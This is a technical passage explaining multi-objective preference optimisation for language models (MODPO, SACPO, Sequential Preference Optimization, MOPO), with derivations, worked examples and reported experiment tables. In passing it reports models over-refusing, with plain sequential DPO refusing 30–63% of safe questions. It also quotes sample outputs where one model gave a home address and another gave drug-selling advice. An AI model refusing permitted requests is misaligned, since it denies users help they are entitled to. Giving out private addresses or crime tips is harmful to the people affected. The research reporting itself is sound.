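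$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\pi_\theta; \mathcal{D}_k) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_k|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in \mathcal{D}_k} \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\big(\hat r_j(x,y_w) - \hat r_j(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right).$$

This loss modifies the DPO loss by subtracting the other dimensions' weighted reward gap and dividing by $w_k$. These changes take two extra lines of code. If dimension $k$ has all the weight, both changes disappear and the loss is ordinary DPO.

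### One pair, worked through

Suppose the short answer to a question scores 1 unit higher than the long one on accuracy and 0.4 units lower on completeness. The two dimensions have equal weights, $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss uses the accuracy labels.

The weighted reward gap is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.3$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the target for the policy, a log-ratio gap of 3:

$$\log \frac{\pi_w(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})} - \log \frac{\pi_w(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})} = \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 3.$$

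If the reference policy gives each answer a probability of 50%, the short answer ends up with 95%. At this target, the term inside the sigmoid is

$$\frac{1}{0.5}\big[0.1 \times 3 - 0.5 \times (-0.4)\big] = 2 \times (0.3 + 0.2) = 1,$$

which is the accuracy gap we started with. The model of the labels therefore predicts that labellers find the short answer more accurate 73% of the time, as they do, and training has no reason to move the policy further. Ordinary DPO on the same labels would continue to a log-ratio gap of 10.

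MODPO also gets the preference right in the earlier example where loss weighting reversed it. Training on the accuracy labels with the true completeness margin gives the short answer a lead of 0.52, the same lead it has under the weighted reward.

Other variants of DPO use a margin for a different purpose. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes their common form as $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma_0)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. A positive $\gamma_0$ requires a larger lead for whichever response won. MODPO's margin instead depends on the two responses and changes sign when the label is reversed, so contradictory labels on one pair still share the same target reward difference.

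### The procedure

Zhou and colleagues divide the work into two stages, margin reward modelling and language modelling. In practice a developer has four things to do:

1. Choose the dimension whose preference pairs will appear in the loss.
2. For each of the other dimensions, train a reward model on its dataset or take an existing one.
3. Score both responses in every pair of the chosen dataset with these reward models.
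4. For each weighting, start from the reference policy and minimise the MODPO loss.

The reward models and their scores can be reused for every weighting, so only the last step has to be repeated. Each repetition takes about as much compute as a DPO run.

A margin model can be a conventional reward model that outputs a number, or a language model trained by DPO on the other dimension, with its implicit reward as the score. Zhou and colleagues used a DPO-trained model in their safety experiments, partly because it also serves as the policy for $w_k = 0$, where the MODPO loss is undefined.

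Only the chosen dimension needs comparisons. The margins can come from a classifier, a formula or a word count, which makes MODPO more flexible than methods that need a DPO loss for every dimension. Rule-based dimensions are better suited to the margin because the developer can set their scale there. If they were used as labels in the loss, they would keep pushing the policy towards the same response, as in the earlier conciseness example.

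### When MODPO matches reinforcement learning

MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, under these conditions:

- The labels in $\mathcal{D}_k$ follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the margin rewards equal the true rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt.
- There are enough labelled pairs to determine the reward gaps between all responses to all relevant prompts.
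- The policy can represent any distribution over responses.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

The proof must show that any possible reward $r_k$ can be written in terms of a policy and a margin. Multiplying any reward for dimension $k$ by $w_k$ and adding the other dimensions' weighted rewards gives another reward, which has an optimal policy under the KL penalty. Subtracting the other dimensions' weighted rewards and dividing by $w_k$ recovers the original reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Every possible pattern of Bradley-Terry labels therefore corresponds to some policy, and the policy that fits the true labels is $\pi_w$.

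The theorem doesn't guarantee equal results in practice. Reinforcement learning samples new responses from the policy and scores them, while MODPO trains only on stored pairs. A real network also can't represent every distribution, so the earlier example in which DPO lowered the average reward applies to MODPO too. Reinforcement learning can also fail, for example when training is unstable, so either method could come closer to the shared optimum.

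### How an error in the margin reaches the policy

With unlimited labels for dimension $k$, the fitted gap in implicit reward is $w_k \Delta r_k + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \Delta \hat r_j$, where $\Delta$ stands for the difference between the two responses. If the margin model for dimension $j$ misjudges its gap by $e_j$, the policy's log-ratio gap therefore moves by

$$\frac{w_j\, e_j}{\beta}.$$

In the worked example, if the completeness model outputs a gap of −1 when the true gap is −0.4, the error of −0.6 lowers the log-ratio gap from 3 to 0. The short answer's probability then falls from 95% to 50%. The same error has a larger effect when $\beta$ is smaller.

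A developer cannot detect an error in the margin from the training loss. At the wrong target, the term inside the sigmoid is still $2 \times (0 + 0.5) = 1$, so the fit to the accuracy labels is just as good. The accuracy labels contain no information about completeness, so they cannot correct the margin. The developer has to check the margin model separately against completeness labels.

That check should use pairs from the dataset in the loss, because those are the pairs the margin model has to score. This is easy in BeaverTails, where every pair has both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label, but harder when the dimensions come from separate datasets. A harmlessness model trained on requests for help with crimes might have learned to favour short refusals. It could then give the shorter of two equally harmless bread recipes a higher score and push the policy towards unhelpful answers.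 An error that raises both scores equally does no damage, because the margin depends only on the difference between them.

When each dimension has its own dataset, the one used in the loss may lack prompts that matter for the others. If it contains only cooking questions, MODPO never applies the harmlessness margin to a dangerous request, and the policy's behaviour on such requests depends on how the network generalises. When both dimensions have preference data, it may therefore be better to use the dataset with the dangerous requests in the loss, or to add labelled pairs for such requests.

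### Very small weights

Dividing by $w_k$ makes the loss hard to minimise when $w_k$ is close to zero. The table below uses the same pair of answers, with the accuracy labels in the loss. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the predicted label depends only on the margin. The last column gives the curvature of the loss with respect to the implicit reward gap, measured at the minimum and relative to the curvature at equal weights.

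| Weight on accuracy | Target log-ratio gap | Predicted chance that the short answer wins on accuracy, before training | Relative curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 60% | 1 |
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 83% | 6 |
| 0.05 | −3.3 | 99.95% | 100 |
| 0.01 | −3.9 | almost 100% | 2,500 |

The true chance is 73% in every row, which is an ordinary target, but it is hard to reach in training. At a weight of 0.05, a label in favour of the short answer has almost no effect at the start, while a label in favour of the long one produces a gradient about 17 times as large as it would at equal weights. A minority of labels therefore produces most of the gradient, which makes training noisy. Near the minimum, the loss curves so sharply that plain gradient descent needs steps about 100 times smaller to remain stable. Adam, the optimiser that Zhou and colleagues used, adapts its step size to the typical gradient,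 but the gradients still vary from label to label.

Multiplying the whole loss by $w_k$ caps the gradient without moving the minimum. The curvature still grows as $w_k$ shrinks, but only in proportion to $1/w_k$. If the other dimension also has preference pairs, the simplest remedy is to swap their roles so that the dimension with the larger weight is always the one in the loss.

An experiment in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) appears to show the problem. It repeated the safety experiment with PKU-SafeRLHF data, training on helpfulness with harmlessness as the margin. The model with a helpfulness weight of 0.1 scored −0.22 on helpfulness and 2.53 on harm, while the model with a weight of 0.2 was both more helpful (0.99) and less harmful (2.10). If both models had been optimal for their weights, neither could have beaten the other on both KL-penalised scores, so imperfect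 training is a likely cause. But the models at weights of 0.7 and 0.9 were also worse on both scores than the models at 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. Each weighting had only one run, so ordinary variation between runs could explain all three cases without any special effect of small weights.

### Random labels when no dimension has comparisons

MODPO needs a preference dataset for at least one dimension. If every reward comes from rules or existing models, Zhou and colleagues suggest sampling pairs of responses from the reference policy and choosing each winner by a coin toss. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these random labels correspond to a reward that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the dummy dimension has no effect on the optimal policy.

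All the real dimensions then go into the margin, and the factor $1/w_k$ disappears:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \sum_j w_j\big(\hat r_j(x,y_w) - \hat r_j(x,y_l)\big)\right).$$

The loss, averaged over the coin tosses, is lowest when the term inside the sigmoid is zero, that is, when the gap in implicit reward equals the gap in weighted reward. In the worked example, this again gives an implicit reward gap of 0.3 and a log-ratio gap of 3.

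If $d$ is the difference between the two gaps, the average loss is roughly $\log 2 + d^2/8$ when $d$ is small, so training behaves like least-squares regression. For large differences the loss grows only linearly, which limits the influence of outliers. The coin toss isn't necessary, because including every pair once in each order gives the same average with less noise.

The variant also avoids the problem with small weights because it doesn't divide by $w_k$. But it needs a reward model for every dimension, and an error in any of them directly affects the policy.

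### The original experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 7-billion-parameter models, using Alpaca for safety and LLaMA for question answering. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged.

The safety experiment used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, with helpfulness in the loss and harmlessness as the margin. In one version, two public reward models relabelled the pairs and later scored the trained policies. MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because exploration soon leads a policy to refuse, which is harmless. At $\beta = 0.1$ the two methods moved equally far from the reference policy for a given reward. At $\beta = 0.5$ MODPO's advantage was clearer,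 but it moved slightly further from the reference than reinforcement learning did.

MODPO also outperformed loss weighting and merged models at both values of $\beta$. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of its lead over loss weighting to learning one objective at a time, because two sets of noisy labels may interfere with each other. The lead may also come from the difference in target policy described in the previous section, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

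In the experiments with the original human labels, GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, and MODPO again had better trade-offs between the two than reinforcement learning. In the sample answers, the model trained on helpfulness alone supplied a home address for the Secretary of State when asked for one. At a helpfulness weight of 0.4 the model gave an office address, and at 0.1 it refused. But an intermediate weight didn't always produce a sensible compromise. Asked how to sell drugs, the model at 0.4 declined because doing so would be illegal, then recommended researching the local market.

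The question-answering experiments used the QA-Feedback dataset. Overall preference went into the loss, and a public reward model for relevance, factuality or completeness supplied the margin. MODPO did better than reinforcement learning in all three combinations. Its lead was largest for relevance and factuality, possibly because their stepwise rewards give reinforcement learning noisier gradients. When factuality or completeness had most of the weight, the model sometimes copied whole passages from its source.

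Zhou and colleagues also ran two experiments with three dimensions. One combined relevance, factuality and completeness through random labels, and the other combined relevance and factuality as margins with overall preference in the loss. MODPO had the better trade-offs in both.

The saving in computation was substantial:

| Task | MODPO, GPU hours per model | Reinforcement learning, GPU hours per model |
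|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

Five safety models with different weights would therefore take about 20 hours instead of 69, plus the time to train the margin model once. The method is faster because it doesn't generate and score new responses during training.

On the safety task, Zhou and colleagues also tried swapping the datasets used for the loss and the margin, and replacing the implicit reward with a linear layer on top of the reference model. No version was consistently better. In theory, swapping the datasets shouldn't matter, because the weighted reward is the same either way. But this was a favourable test, since both BeaverTails datasets label the same pairs and the margin model never had to score unfamiliar material.

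### Comparisons by other groups

Other researchers have mostly used MODPO as a baseline for their own methods, which they have more reason to tune than MODPO. Even so, MODPO has usually beaten the simpler alternatives. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that it generally outperformed merged models and loss weighting on BeaverTails and on HelpSteer, another dataset with several ratings per response.

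Beikzadeh, Asadollah Salmanpour and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*. They trained Mistral-7B to answer people seeking mental health support, with empathy in the loss and safety as the margin. GPT-5 played patients based on survey responses and compared the models' answers to 600 questions. The table shows each model's average win rate against the others.

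| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| DPO on both losses jointly | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Merged models | 52.5% | 58.4% |

MODPO was significantly better than the joint loss on empathy, and the two were indistinguishable on safety. MODPO's compromise between the two objectives was a loss of 16 points on empathy for a gain of about 15 on safety.

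MODPO's results against newer methods are mixed. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed MOD, which combines the predictions of separately trained models during generation. MODPO did slightly better than MOD on BeaverTails, averaged over three runs, but Li and colleagues found the opposite with a different base model.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) compared MODPO on Llama 3.1 8B with RiC, which conditions the model on the desired trade-off through its prompt. MODPO's normalised scores were lower than RiC's for helpfulness (0.32 against 0.41) and harmlessness (0.33 against 0.47), but it scored higher on avoiding hallucinations (0.46 against 0.40) and staying faithful to the source (0.46 against 0.42).

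The widest gap appears in a comparison from *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026). Huang, Lin and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on safety pairs from SafeRLHF and helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Method | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on the pooled data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
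| Merged models | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MOD | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MO-ODPO is an online version of DPO, so it trains on responses that the policy generates during training. MORA, Huang and colleagues' method, rewrites prompts so that each one calls for both safety and helpfulness, and therefore also trains on different data. MODPO scored better on both measures than the methods above it in the table but was far less safe than the two below it. The two datasets here contain different kinds of prompts, so the margin model had to score unfamiliar pairs. This may have contributed to the low harmless rate, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

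### How the data affect the trade-off

Li and colleagues also trained policies with MODPO on datasets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting. Results on both dimensions got worse as the share of conflicting pairs rose. With fewer conflicting pairs, changing the weights had less effect on the policy.

The choice of pairs may explain much of this. With no conflicting pairs, the two datasets have identical labels, so there is nothing to trade off. Unanimous labels also exaggerate the reward gaps, as the earlier result showed, which moves the policy further from the reference. If every pair conflicts, one dataset's labels are the reverse of the other's, so the fitted gaps are exact opposites. At equal weights they cancel and leave the policy at the reference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MODPO handles conflict badly on a representative sample of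 pairs.

Tsoi and Dönmez studied seven pairs of dimensions, always with helpfulness in the loss. On HelpSteer, the rate of conflicting labels was a good guide to the outcome. Correctness conflicted with helpfulness on 3% of pairs and coherence on 7%, and MODPO improved both dimensions at every weight. Conciseness conflicted with helpfulness on 77% of pairs and produced a clear trade-off:

| Weight on helpfulness | Average length in words | Helpfulness score | Verbosity score |
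|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 202 | 0.621 | 0.420 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 0.573 | 0.282 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 0.628 | 0.343 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 0.684 | 0.428 |
| 0.8 | 217 | 0.696 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 275 | 0.690 | 0.547 |

Most of the gain in helpfulness came before the weight reached 0.6. Beyond that, the answers more than doubled in length with almost no further benefit. Reversing the sign of the margin made MODPO favour longer answers instead.

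On UltraFeedback the conflict rates were also fairly low, between 16% and 19%, but the scores for honesty, instruction following and truthfulness all fell below the reference policy's at every weight. The models wrote very long, repetitive answers, averaging up to about 970 words compared with 234 for the reference. Tsoi and Dönmez then generated new answers from the same models with a penalty on repetition. Honesty and instruction following now scored above the reference at every weight, together with helpfulness, while truthfulness remained below it. The apparent conflict therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text, although the reward model used for scoring may also be biased against repetition.

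There is less evidence for larger numbers of dimensions. Beikzadeh and colleagues' MODPO model trained only on empathy and safety beat the untrained model on safety in 69.8% of comparisons and lost in 29.7%. Their models trained on five or six criteria, including safety, had no significant safety advantage over the untrained model. The six-criterion model still had an average win rate of 74.1% on overall preference, compared with 1.1% for the untrained model. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on safety to spreading the training over more objectives.

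## Training in sequence, setting minimum levels and favouring the worst dimension

Each set of weights fixes how much of one dimension can be traded for another. With equal weights, a large enough gain in completeness makes up for any loss of accuracy. The developer of a medical chatbot may instead want the most complete answers whose accuracy stays above a minimum. Another developer may want the worse of the two qualities to be as good as possible. Several methods related to DPO are designed for these aims. In theory, most of them still arrive at a set of weights, but they find the weights during training or determine them through other settings.

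### How a minimum level becomes a weight

Suppose a developer wants to maximise the reward $r_1$ while keeping the expected value of $r_2$ at or above a level $b$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] \geq b.$$

The standard approach charges the policy a price $\lambda \geq 0$, called a multiplier, for each unit by which it misses the minimum:

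$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] - b\big).$$

For a fixed multiplier, this is the familiar objective with the reward $r_1 + \lambda r_2$, so the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \lambda\, r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

It is also the weighted optimum with a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the constrained dimension and a penalty of $\beta/(1+\lambda)$. Training finds the multiplier by raising it when the policy is below the minimum and lowering it, though never below zero, when the policy is above:

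$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_2])\big).$$

Take the earlier example with short, balanced and long answers at $\beta = 1$, and maximise completeness subject to a minimum expected accuracy. With a minimum of 1.2 and a step size of $\eta = 1$, the multiplier starts at 0, moves to 0.52, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.81, and settles at 0.83. Other minimums give these results:

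| Minimum accuracy | Multiplier | Equivalent weight on accuracy | Short / balanced / long | Expected completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 / 0.35 / 0.57 | 1.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.48 / 0.38 | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.55 / 0.26 | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.55 | 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.61 / 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 1.8 | 3.87 | 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.39 / 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 1.99 | 10.8 | 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.03 |

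A minimum expected accuracy of 0.6 changes nothing, because the completeness optimum already reaches 0.68. Above 0.68, the multiplier is the rate at which raising the minimum lowers the KL-penalised completeness score. Raising the minimum by 0.01 lowers that score by about 0.008 at a minimum of 1.2, and by about 0.039 at 1.8.

The minimum applies to an average, so with a minimum of 1.2 the policy still gives the long answer, which has no accuracy reward, 26% of the time. Someone who can't tolerate any inaccurate answers needs a different kind of rule.

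Sometimes no policy can meet all the minimums. Suppose the developer maximises some third quality and requires at least 1.6 on both accuracy and completeness. The balanced answer earns 1.5 on each, and the other two earn a total of 2, so the two expected rewards can never add up to more than 3, while the minimums add up to 3.2. The sum of the two multipliers therefore rises by at least $0.2\eta$ at every step. The policy ends up giving the balanced answer almost every time, and the third quality and the KL penalty lose all influence. A multiplier that keeps climbing is a sign that the minimums are out of reach, or nearly so.

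Weights and constraints lead to the same policies when the minimums are feasible, the policy can represent any distribution, and the convexity described earlier holds. In practice, they differ in what the developer has to specify. With constraints, the developer sets each minimum in the units of its own dimension and doesn't have to decide how much accuracy one unit of completeness is worth.

### Constrained alignment in two DPO runs

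The factor $e^{(r_1+\lambda r_2)/\beta}$ in the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ is a product of two exponentials, so a developer can apply them one after the other. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called SACPO. It first runs DPO on the helpfulness data with penalty $\beta$, then on the safety data with the helpful policy as the new reference and a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$.

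In the three-answer example with a minimum accuracy of 1.2, the completeness run at $\beta = 1$ gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57. The accuracy run at $\beta = 1/0.83 \approx 1.2$ then changes them to 0.19, 0.55 and 0.26, which match the table. In theory, the order of the runs makes no difference as long as each dimension keeps its own penalty. The factorisation depends on the form of KL divergence used here and fails for other ways of measuring distance from the reference.

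Each run uses only its own dataset, so the two datasets can have different prompts. One of them can consist of single responses marked good or bad, because another loss can replace DPO in either step. Safe RLHF, an earlier method by Dai and colleagues, solves the same kind of problem with two reward models and reinforcement learning, and updates the multiplier during training. SACPO uses neither reward models nor reinforcement learning, but it needs a value for $\lambda$ before the second run, and the right value depends on the minimum. A developer has to try several values and measure safety each time. Wachi and colleagues also describe a version that adjusts the balance with less computation by merging models.

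They do limit the search. If some cautious policy $\bar\pi$ exceeds the minimum by $\xi > 0$, the right multiplier satisfies

$$0 \leq \lambda^* \leq \frac{R(\pi^*) - R(\bar\pi)}{\xi},$$

where $R$ is the KL-penalised score on the main dimension and $\pi^*$ is the constrained optimum. A policy that refuses anything doubtful will often serve as $\bar\pi$. In the example, the accuracy optimum gives an upper limit of 1.66, twice the true value of 0.83.

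Wachi and colleagues prove upper bounds on both the lost reward and the violation of the safety constraint under mild assumptions. A simple case shows why such bounds exist. Suppose both runs are perfect and only the multiplier is wrong. Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected safety reward and $B$ the largest gap in safety reward between two responses to a prompt. Then

$$R(\pi^*) - R(\pi_\lambda) \leq \lambda\,\big(G(\pi_\lambda) - b\big) \quad \text{and} \quad b - G(\pi_\lambda) \leq \frac{B^2}{4\beta}\,(\lambda^* - \lambda).$$

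The left inequality applies when the multiplier is too high, and holds because $\pi_\lambda$ maximises $R + \lambda G$ and $\pi^*$ meets the minimum. The right inequality applies when the multiplier is too low. It holds because $G$ rises with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the variance of the safety reward divided by $\beta$, and that variance can't exceed $B^2/4$. In the example, a multiplier of 1 makes the main score 0.08 lower than necessary, compared with a bound of 0.09. A multiplier of 0.5 leaves accuracy 0.20 below its minimum, compared with a bound of 0.33. The violation bound grows as $\beta$ shrinks, so at the small values of $\beta$ common in practice, a slightly low multiplier could cause a serious violation.

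In experiments with Alpaca-7B, SACPO produced more helpful and more harmless models than Safe RLHF did.

### Sequential Preference Optimization

*Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) also trains on one dimension per round. The goal of each round is to maximise the reward on the new dimension while keeping the policy close to the previous one and the reward on every earlier dimension above a threshold.

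The first round is ordinary DPO and turns the starting policy $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second has the solution

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ acts as the multiplier for the first dimension. The first round has already expressed $r_1$ through the ratio of $\pi_1$ to $\pi_0$, so no reward model is necessary. With $\phi_i$ for the log-ratio gap that round $i$ creates between the winner and the loser, the loss for each pair in the second dataset is

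$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi_2 - \alpha\beta\phi_1\big), \qquad \phi_i = \log\frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The term $\alpha\beta\phi_1$ works like MODPO's margin.

Substituting the formula for $\pi_1$ shows what the order of the rounds changes:

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

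The earlier dimension has a weight of $1+\alpha$ and the later one has a weight of 1. At the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, the normalised weights are 52% and 48%, and reversing the order swaps them. After four rounds, the unnormalised weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the method is the same as plain sequential DPO, which in theory weights the dimensions equally and causes no forgetting.

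A model trained with plain sequential DPO forgets much of what it learned in earlier stages. Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on helpfulness and then harmlessness, using PKU-SafeRLHF data with added contradictions such as harmless but unhelpful refusals. GPT-4 compared the answers, and the table shows how often it preferred those from Sequential Preference Optimization.

| Opponent | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 13B | Harmlessness, 13B |
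|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 78.0% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 54.3% |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 47.7% | 65.8% | 44.1% | 77.6% |
| DPO on harmlessness alone | 68.6% | 46.3% | 66.3% | 51.0% |

Sequential Preference Optimization did well at preserving the earlier dimension, and was only slightly less helpful than models trained for helpfulness alone. It refused none of 200 safe questions, while plain sequential DPO refused between 30% and 63% of them, depending on how long the second round of training lasted.

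The theory doesn't explain this success. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.05 changes the weights only from 50% each to 51% and 49%, yet the helpfulness reward jumped from 1.42 to 6.53 and the harmlessness reward fell from 2.29 to 1.30. Raising $\alpha$ further, to 0.7, added only 0.60 to the helpfulness reward but lowered the harmlessness reward to −1.42. The collapse at $\alpha = 0$ probably comes from overfitting in the second round, which the theory leaves out, but it isn't clear why such a small margin prevents it.

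The main experiments also fix $\alpha$ in advance, so they don't enforce the thresholds in the constrained problem. Lou and colleagues propose adjusting $\alpha$ during training to hold earlier rewards near a chosen level, which would bring the method closer to its stated aim.

Training on the unmodified dataset used the reverse order, with harmlessness first. The data also differed, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of order.

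A test with four dimensions gives a better idea of how position in the training sequence matters. Each dimension rewarded the presence of its own special token, so an ideal response would contain all four.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Preference Optimization | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

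With weights of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, the results should have declined steadily from the first token to the last. They did for the first three, but the last token did better than expected, perhaps because the model learned it most recently. On real data from HelpSteer2, the advantage over plain sequential DPO was much smaller. Sequential Preference Optimization won 57.3% of comparisons on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness, 57.6% on coherence and 49.4% on verbosity, listed here in the order the model learned them.

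### Minimum levels on win rates

The method in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, known as MOPO, maximises one primary dimension and puts lower bounds on all the others. It works with win rates instead of rewards. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a response beats a typical alternative on the primary dimension, and $q_k(y)$ the same for a secondary dimension $k$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[p(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[q_k(y)] \geq b_k \;\text{ for every } k,$$

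where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. With a multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each bound, the solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k q_k(y)}{\tau}\right).$$

At $\tau = 0.08$, the value used in training, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons on the primary dimension gets 3.5 times as much extra weight as one that wins 50%, if the two are equal on the other dimensions.

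Win rates need no reward model and no Bradley-Terry assumption. But they share two weaknesses with loss weighting. They depend on which alternatives are in the data, and they can't exceed 1 however much better a response is.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Make a cautious estimate of the policy's win rate on each secondary dimension.
2. Raise the multiplier of any dimension whose estimate is below its bound, and lower the others, but not below zero.
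3. Use the formula to calculate how much more likely each stored response should be than under the reference policy.
4. Train the policy to imitate the stored responses, weighted by these ratios.

Step 1 needs caution because a win rate estimated from limited data can be too high, in which case the real policy would break its bound. MOPO therefore uses the lowest estimate it can get by reweighting the data within a KL divergence of 0.15.

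Every 500 steps, MOPO also replaces the reference policy with an earlier version of the policy in training and sets each bound to 99.95% of the level that version reached. With exact estimates, these bounds are always feasible because the earlier version already meets them. This schedule limits further losses, but it doesn't guarantee a level the developer chose. If the model starts out unsafe, the first safety bound is low. Because the reference keeps changing, the KL penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

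Developers can still set fixed bounds. One experiment required the average answer length to stay within a given range, and it did in every case, while helpfulness improved. Some individual answers could be too long or too short, since the bounds apply only to averages. There is no proof yet that the full algorithm meets its bounds.

The main comparisons measured average rewards. These are the results for Zephyr-7B with three objectives:

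| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on pairs where dimensions agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO with a log barrier | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| MOPO with multipliers | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

PARM uses a single reward model, conditioned on the user's preferences, to guide generation. The log-barrier version of MOPO replaces the multipliers with a penalty that grows steeply near each bound.

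In these results, MOPO did not consistently Pareto-dominate the baselines, although the conference slides for *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* describe it as doing so. In the three-objective test, PARM was more harmless than MOPO with multipliers on all five models, and better on all three objectives on the smallest, phi-1.5. With two objectives, MOPO was usually ahead, but often by no more than the variation between runs.

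*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* also argues that weighted sums cannot recover the whole Pareto front, using two toy problems in which a response is a number between 0 and 1. In one, a weighted sum without a KL penalty always selects 0 or 1, while a constraint can select a number in between. But for the prompt $x = 0$, the response 0.5 gets rewards of 0.25 and −0.41, while choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives higher averages of 0.50 and −0.35. The intermediate response is better only for someone who needs a single fixed answer, so for policies that can randomise, the constraint finds no trade-off that a weighted sum would miss.

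### Raising the worst dimension by changing the weights

Someone without a particular minimum in mind may simply want no dimension to be much worse than the others. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of averages that can express this:

$$A_p(z) = \Big(\sum_k a_k\, z_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \leq 1.$$

Here $z_k$ is the policy's KL-penalised score on dimension $k$ and the $a_k$ are importance weights. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary weighted average. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to low scores, and as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ only the lowest score counts. The formula requires non-negative scores.

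The usual closed form applies only when $p = 1$, so Xiong and Singh break the problem into a series of ordinary weighted problems. The developer picks a target level $c$, and the target set contains every combination of scores with $A_p(z) \geq c$. In each round, the algorithm finds the point in the target set nearest to the average scores so far, and uses the direction from those averages to that point as the next weights. It returns a policy that chooses at random among the policies from all the rounds. This algorithm shares the name MOPO with another method.

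In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, suppose the target is at least 1.3 on both dimensions and the first weights put 75% on accuracy:

| Round | Weight on accuracy | Accuracy and completeness scores | Averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
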